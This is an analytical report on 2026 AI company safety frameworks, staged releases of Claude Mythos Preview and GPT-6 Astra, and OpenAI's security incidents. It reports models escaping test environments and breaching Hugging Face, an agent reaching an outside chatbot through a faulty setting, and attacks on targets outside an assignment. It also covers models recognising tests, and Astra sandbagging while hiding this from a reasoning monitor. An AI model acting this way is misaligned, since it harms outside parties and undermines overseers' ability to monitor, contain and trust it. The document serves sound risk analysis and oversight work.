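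Anthropic's reason is that developers face a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

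Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it clearly leads with a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses the lead first. If all rivals with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers the case that motivated the change, in which rivals are close and their safeguards are weak. In that case, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but promises only a stricter procedure. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the company's assessment. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

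"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has redefined twice since February. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if models normally became 9 times better in a year by some measure of computing power and algorithms, they would become about 81 times better in a year at double the speed.

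In October, METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which could put the company at its threshold or well short of it, depending on the baseline and whether the trend continues. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement requires a fivefold acceleration for several months. The same rate of progress could therefore require one company to act but not the other.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some it uses only internally. Anthropic must explain in the report whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. This resembles the regular company-wide reporting that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, and is more informative than a statement that a model is below a threshold. But Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis after finding that a model already in internal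 use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so outsiders may learn about those risks only after the model has been in use for weeks.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

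Fortune (2025) reported that the revision divided safety experts. Some welcomed the improvements, but the company had said it would release nothing above "medium risk", and it might now release a "critical" model if a rival had already released one.

The last condition, that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, still lets OpenAI weaken them considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 90%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 91% and still meet the condition, though nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but the framework doesn't define a meaningful increase, and the company that wants to relax its safeguards decides whether the increase is meaningful.

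In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would rewrite the framework. An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, appeared to have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes temporary pauses in training and a plan to combine safeguards for training and deployment in one framework.

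OpenAI's old framework concentrated on deployment. A model rated High needed protection against theft during development, but the full safeguards applied only at deployment, unless the model reached Critical. The company monitored what it considered its riskiest training and internal use, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

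OpenAI had also expected in 2025 to update its framework before any model became Critical. *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, when the update was still unfinished. The company had defined stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, so it was writing part of the missing standard when it already had a model that needed it. Developers should set acceptance criteria before they have a model to apply them to.

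Parts of the replacement have appeared. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a goal for now and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI brought in four outside organisations in November, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models and safeguards on site.

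The published frameworks compare as follows:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Its own experts, with outside review required in some cases | Its own staff, with outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted |
| When | Every 3–6 months, with extra analysis for major new models | Before each significant deployment, and during development for the most dangerous models |
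| Who accepts the risk | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and Trust | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| What is acceptable | Risks that the benefits justify | Severe risks that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" |

### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They graded all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

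Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion, which shows what a company could reach by copying its competitors:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
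| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow boards, audits and risk officers from older industries. Few had done so, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. The ceiling is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests nobody yet knows how to do this well for frontier AI.

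Most companies made almost no commitment to look for dangers outside their predefined categories. OpenAI's categories include a danger only if, among other things, the company can measure the relevant ability, so a serious danger with no good test gets less attention. The company does list some less well-understood dangers separately for research, including a model's ability to undermine its safeguards or to hide what it can do in tests.

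Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Plans for preventing loss of control consisted mostly of research directions. Many important commitments contained phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account.

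The scores measure published commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Grading also involves judgment, and the graders checked whether commitments were present more than whether they were good. Some of them had also written the ideal framework used for grading, so a company with a different but reasonable approach could lose marks. But the low ranking of risk tolerance doesn't depend much on these choices, because anyone can check that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster.

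The study predates Anthropic's 2026 policy. The new Risk Reports and provisions for outside review would probably raise the policy's score, but the loss of the unconditional commitment to pause would lower it, because the ideal framework requires a pause when safeguards fall short.

### Why a threshold does not define acceptable risk

Companies sometimes treat a capability threshold as an acceptance criterion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the standard order of risk assessment, in which an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk before it looks for possible causes of harm. A dangerous capability is one such cause, so a company that finds one in a model still has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the estimate with its criteria.

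The most obvious omission is **likelihood**. The chance of a disaster also depends on how many people try to cause one and how often the safeguards fail. If $n$ people try in a year, each has a chance $u$ of getting past the safeguards, and each who does so has a chance $s$ of succeeding, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-(1-us)^n$$

assuming the attempts are independent. In an invented example, 200 people a year seek a model's help with a biological attack. One model is below the threshold, so it has no special safeguards, and another is above it:

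| Model | Chance of success with the model's help | Requests that safeguards stop | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below the threshold | 0.05% | None | 10% |
| Above the threshold | 1% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Above the threshold | 1% | 99% | 2% |
| Above the threshold | 1% | 90% | 18% |
| Above the threshold | 1% | None | 87% |

The less capable model is riskier than the more capable one with good safeguards. Two models on the same side of the threshold can differ in risk by a factor of several hundred, depending on how often their safeguards fail. The last row could describe a model after someone publishes a jailbreak that works every time or steals the model's weights.

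OpenAI's Safeguards Report should cover some of this, because it must include an assessment of the residual risk. But without a numerical limit, the Safety Advisory Group could approve the model at 0.2%, 2% or 18% and call the risk sufficiently minimized in each case.

Thresholds also apply to one danger at a time, while people face the combined risk. If a company accepts a 2% yearly chance of disaster in each of three categories, and the dangers are independent, its total yearly risk is almost 6%. Five such companies would together create a yearly risk of about 26%. Someone in each company therefore needs to assess its combined risk, and someone outside needs to do the same for the whole industry.

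It's unclear who does the first job at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 and divided the work by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to a corrected account in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that the leaders for each kind of danger report to its head of safety.

Many frameworks also lack a **safety margin**. Anthropic's first policy had one: it required the company to test a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and the tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer before the threshold. If they worked as intended, a model that passed could grow fourfold by the next round and still be below the threshold. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because nobody could reliably predict how much more computing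 power would take a model past the threshold.

That was an honest reason, but a larger margin is usually needed when a measurement is uncertain. At the recent pace, AI time horizons would more than triple between two assessments six months apart. A company that can't tell how far its model is from a threshold could install the safeguards early, as Anthropic did in a small way with its sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

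Thresholds are still useful. A company can use them to decide when to begin the expensive work of building safeguards, and testers can check an ability much more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack. A reasonable compromise would keep the threshold as a trigger and add a stated limit on the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. If the company cannot defend a single number, it could publish a range, as with nuclear reactors.

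### Quick revisions and weaker promises

Companies can change their rules much faster than governments. Anthropic published its first safety policy ten months after the release of ChatGPT and had revised it eight times by July 2026. When readers found the definition of its automated research threshold ambiguous, it published a clarification within six weeks. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, took decades to set their safety goals.

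OpenAI has been slower, taking 16 months to produce the second version of its framework and another 16 to announce that it needed a third. In May 2026, in a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still described the existing framework as the foundation of its approach, although the framework's treatment of training was already out of date.

A company under competitive pressure could use the same freedom to loosen its rules. Some of Anthropic's revisions have tightened its policy and others have relaxed it. In April 2026, for example, a revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review. But in May 2025, the company stopped requiring its existing security standard to protect against all sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released the first model subject to that standard. Anthropic argued that theft by employees added little to the particular risks involved.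 That may be right, but the timing would make an outsider suspicious.

The change of February 2026 was much larger. Critics made it part of a wider complaint in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort. Its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatories within a week and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

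The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several Nobel laureates. They disagree on many other issues. Nate Soares runs an institute that warns AI could cause human extinction, while Guillaume Verdon is best known for wanting AI to advance faster. Some, such as a co-founder of the AI developer xAI, have worked for Anthropic's competitors. Because the signatories are so varied, a single ideology is unlikely to explain their complaint, but they may also disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

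It is fair to say that the pledge to pause was weakened, since an unconditional promise became a conditional one. It is harder to defend the claim that the companies changed their policies quietly. Anthropic announced its new policy, gave its reasons and kept the old versions online, and OpenAI published its clause on rivals.

Whether the change was justified depends partly on the type of risk. Suppose 1,000 people each make a dangerous request. Anthropic receives 400 of the requests and stops 99%, while its rivals receive 600 and stop 97%, so 22 succeed. If Anthropic withdrew its models and everyone went to the rivals, 30 would succeed. Anthropic's argument therefore works for misuse of abilities that are already widely available.

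The argument that pausing alone achieves little is weaker when a developer is building a more powerful model than anyone else has. Rivals have no equivalent to offer yet, and the leader's success may encourage them to go faster. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead reflects this, but the company can be at the frontier without a clear lead, as several developers now are. Each could argue that pausing alone would achieve little, and all would continue. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

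A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to pause. If it had intended from the start to pause only if others did, it could have written that in 2023. Anthropic may well have been right that it could not keep the promise, and if so, admitting that was better than breaking the promise later. But the episode is strong evidence that outsiders should not rely on a voluntary commitment to stop.

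Companies could keep most of the benefit of quick revision by letting changes that tighten a rule take effect immediately, while requiring approval from an outside body and several months' notice for changes that loosen one. Loosened rules would not apply to any model already in testing. Under this system, Anthropic could have clarified its research threshold in six weeks, but could not have narrowed a security standard eight days before using it.

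In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared safety standards. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and these limits would evolve over time. The education researcher Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thinks this amounts to having no limits. This criticism is too harsh if someone independent of the developers decides when a limit may move, but probably about right if the developers decide among themselves.

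## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: release in stages

Company frameworks mostly treat release as a single decision, while staged release splits it into several. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English. The company feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In February it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

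OpenAI had time between releases to study each size of the model before publishing the next. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August the company had found no malicious use of the versions already available. It also knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, as had two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling. Other developers then released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

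The lack of misuse was weak evidence about the full model, since the smaller versions may not have been worth misusing. OpenAI also couldn't reverse any step, because it had published the weights. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI kept their models on computers they controlled, so they could vary who used them and for what, and withdraw access if a step went badly.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

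Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial online guide. The company announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes "a striking leap" in many scores.

The most worrying results were in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access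 into complete control of a machine. It did nearly all the searching without human guidance.

Mythos Preview was also Anthropic's best-behaved model. *Overview*, another part of the unofficial guide, reports that the rate of destructive actions in tests had fallen to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier, yet the model posed the greatest risk from misaligned behaviour of any Anthropic model. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage with each lapse. If each lapse did 100 times as much damage, the expected damage would roughly triple even though the rate fell by a factor of about 31.

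Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn noted that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Anthropic restricted access because attackers could use the same abilities as defenders, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It set up Project Glasswing to give defenders access first. The first users were 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

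*Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that by 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. People could no longer check, report and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. In June, after working with the partners and the US government, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations.

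### How large was the leap?

Restricting access to a model makes the developer's claims about it harder to check. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate Mythos and didn't know how much people had helped it. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos on a range of cybersecurity tests, and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch.

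In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It assessed the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them, or turn them into working attacks. It found that the jump in exploitation was real and large, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5.

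Epoch AI could not establish how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. The number of reported flaws rose sharply after Glasswing began, but so did spending on the search. If a company spends $1 million on an older model and finds 100 flaws, then spends $10 million on a new one and finds 1,000, the new model has found ten times as many flaws but no more per dollar. A fair test would give both models the same budget and the same code, but there is no such comparison for Glasswing's 10,000 flaws.

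If money explains most of the discoveries, the case for restricting access is weaker, because attackers with large budgets could have found many of the same flaws using older models. Paying defenders to search would also have helped, even without Mythos. But the ability that clearly jumped was writing working exploits, which is more useful to attackers because they need an exploit and defenders can often fix a flaw without one. This supports Anthropic's decision to hold the model back at first.

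### Claude Fable 5 and its safeguards

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing it, the company released Claude Fable 5, a new model of the same class. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that in April Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

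Anthropic relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The classifiers also look for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic made them broad so that it could release Fable sooner. At launch they blocked Fable from answering most questions about biology and chemistry, and intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

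Even intervening in 5% of sessions would affect many innocent people. If 1 in 10,000 sessions were malicious, a million sessions would include 100 malicious ones. Classifiers that intervened in 50,000 sessions and caught all 100 would still be wrong in 499 of every 500 interventions. That may be acceptable when the alternative is no access, especially as users still get an answer, but the interventions heavily affect biologists and security researchers.

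Before release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them take enough time and resources that they could be caught before anyone used them widely.

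By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success is compatible with one success every 333 hours. If attackers spent 10,000 hours on the public model in its first week, they might succeed 30 times. This is a rough estimate because it assumes every hour of searching is equally productive. Researchers found ways around the safeguards that month, as Mills reported, and the Commerce Department then required export licences. Anthropic also temporarily suspended access to both models.

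Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models, including business customers' data, for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. The safeguards therefore make the models somewhat less private as well as less useful.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating under its Preparedness Framework for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act through software tools.

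OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but some of the answers were probably in its training data. In one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one recalled from its training data. On a set of flaws disclosed after its training data ended, its best success rate was 31.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

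The stronger evidence came from experts who gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts found that this build lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account in no more than 12 hours.

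Irregular, an outside security company, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating. It chose the higher one, and rating the model too high was a safer mistake to risk than rating it too low.

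The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and it refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provided further protection. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, although OpenAI's own automated search found some that it then had to fix. Another AI system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, but it runs while Astra is working, so some harm could occur before it intervenes.

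OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that a limited group of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days". *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Semafor, 2026) compared this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos, though Astra's first stage was much shorter. The more lasting restriction is on what people can do with the model. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, compared with 92% under the special access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders.

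| | Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Anthropic, with tests by AISI and other outsiders | OpenAI, with tests by AISI, Irregular and other outsiders |
| When | Before limited release in April and general release in June | During development and before release in September |
| What is acceptable | Safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse" | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
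| How long it took | Nine weeks from limited to general release | Just under four weeks from first warning to first release |

OpenAI's leaders made the final decision on Astra after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI announced the Critical rating on the same day as its judgment that the safeguards were good enough. It published the full evidence two days later, when it released the model, so outsiders who had not taken part in the tests could not challenge the evidence beforehand.

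### Tests that a model can recognise

Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that had three days to test Astra, found that the model wrote about being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

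Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognises half of them as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,500 are informative, and the limit rises to 1 in 500. If it recognises 95% of them, the limit is 1 in 50. Testers can count only the cases where the model mentions its suspicion, so they don't know which limit applies.

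Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. It often considered that the targets might not be real. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are simulated, the results exaggerate the danger. However, other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

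OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by rerunning 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation. Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was about as large when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test. This is decent evidence that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor, at least on this kind of work, but weaker evidence of how safe either model is in absolute terms.

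Monitoring the model's reasoning may become less useful too. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over it. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning detected this on fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with almost all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this without being told to. But a capability threshold is of little use if a model can deliberately score below it without anyone noticing.

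### What the extra weeks bought

Limited release should help here because it produces evidence from real work. Anthropic learned from Glasswing that fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, which no laboratory test would have shown. But the first users were defenders with reputations to protect, so their behaviour was weak evidence of how criminals would use the model. Evidence about misuse still had to come from hired attackers, and then from the public release.

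The partners found about 220 serious flaws a day between 7 April and 22 May. If developers could fix 50 a day (a rate invented for illustration), they would have fixed 2,250 by 22 May, and the remaining 7,750 would take another five months even if nobody found any more. In that situation, a longer head start would help only if people used it to fix flaws, and extra engineers would help more than extra access to the model.

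Publishing a fix can also create a danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. The test on which Astra got a perfect score gives models this same information. Anyone slow to install updates becomes an easier target, so hospitals and small companies may need more time after the software's developers have finished their work.

A nine-week delay is substantial in AI, though short by the standards of drug approval. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete would grow by about half in nine weeks. The delay also used up about 30% of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for exploitation. OpenAI released Astra less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

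A developer can't extend its head start once a rival releases a similar model without restrictions. Defenders keep the fixes they have made, but restricting the first model then prevents little further misuse. The early weeks are therefore the most valuable, so a developer should arrange the repair work before announcing what its model can do, since rivals learn from the announcement what is possible.

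### Who goes first

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own first users. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the policy institute IAPS described Glasswing as a programme that limited Mythos to "a few major technology companies". It made sense to start with them because a repair to Linux or a popular browser protects far more people than a repair to one hospital's system, including people who have never heard of the programme.

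The choice also has commercial consequences. The partners could secure their products before competitors outside the programme, and Anthropic planned to charge the partners for the model once the free credits ran out. Organisations in countries with little influence over American companies had no obvious way to ask for a place. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

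Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the right one to run such projects. That body could publish its criteria and hear appeals. It should prioritise organisations by how many people depend on their software and how quickly they can repair it, and reserve some places for public services that could not otherwise afford the work.

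## OpenAI's 2026 security incidents: harm before release

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, but OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

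An assessment timed to public release would therefore have come too late or, in this case, not at all. The harm also happened while OpenAI was assessing how dangerous its models were.

### Testing as a source of harm

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities fully. Such a model is more dangerous than the version customers would get, and outsiders depend on the test environment to contain it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks.

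AISI, the British government's testing body, had a similar accident. It gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have access, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and Meta had also reported escapes during their own tests.

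AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluations could resume. Having an independent body run the tests doesn't make them safe, though it may make the results more credible.

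The earlier formula for when assessment pays counted only the cost of delay. Accidents add another term:

$$p \times q \times L \times (1-r) > C \times t + h \times D$$

where $h$ is the chance that testing causes an accident and $D$ is the damage. If $h$ were 2% and $D$ $500 million (both invented figures), the extra cost would be $10 million, small beside the $800 million cost of delay in the earlier example. This is a good reason to contain tests properly and a poor reason to skip them. But much of $D$ falls on outsiders, so a developer has too little incentive to pay for containment.

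Drug regulators address the risk of harm before release by reviewing the plan for a human trial before the first volunteer takes the drug. AI developers generally start dangerous tests without outside approval.

### Pauses and new rules, July to November

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It began a security response on 5 July. The company then stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

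On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Much of the work on Astra, which OpenAI thought might be Critical for cybersecurity, was also still paused.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time the company had halted development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. The company had also already committed in its framework to pausing if a model became Critical, so it is hard to know how much it would have done in response to the incident alone.

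OpenAI also introduced a rule for when monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were expected to pause the activity.

A second failure came on 20 September, when an agent in a training exercise exploited a faulty setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The fullest account is in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Either staff missed the 30-minute deadline by a wide margin, or the alert wasn't classed as serious enough for it to apply.

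OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers of its network. The public apparently learned of the pause more than a week after it began, since 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported the announcement on 29 September.

OpenAI published its early guidelines on safety cases for training on 28 September, during the pause. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone outside the training team looks for gaps in the team's safety case and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If a new problem undermines the case, staff pause every affected run.

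The guidelines also require a run to stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule wouldn't have helped on 20 September, because someone responded within three minutes.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a stronger rule, under which a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central control system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and research models are cut off if that system fails. If 1,000 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 900,000 actions in two and a half hours but only 3,500 in 35 seconds. They would take 90,000 in the 15 minutes before a person or an automated system detected a problem, so the next improvement would have to come from faster detection.

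OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the stricter security. *Managing frontier AI risk* made the changes more permanent by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

### Risk from internal deployment

Each of OpenAI's three stages relies on a different mix of protections. Alignment here means making a model behave as its developers intend.

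| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in an isolated environment | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside that environment | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

In the research stage, models haven't finished their safety training, and nobody checks every action they take. OpenAI also runs them at a larger scale than customers usually do. It used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

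Internal deployment gives a model access to the internet, staff messages, source code and OpenAI's infrastructure. A misaligned model could leak secrets or damage the systems the company uses to build later models. OpenAI therefore tests a model's alignment before deploying it internally, partly by replaying old coding tasks. It also tests how easily people can monitor the model, because a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes out its plan.

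These tests can miss problems that appear only in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited staff use of a model designed for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted, and staff found new kinds of failure that the evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new tests based on those failures. Limited internal use is a form of staged release and can reveal a great deal before customers get the model. However, the July incident showed that it can also put people outside the company at risk.

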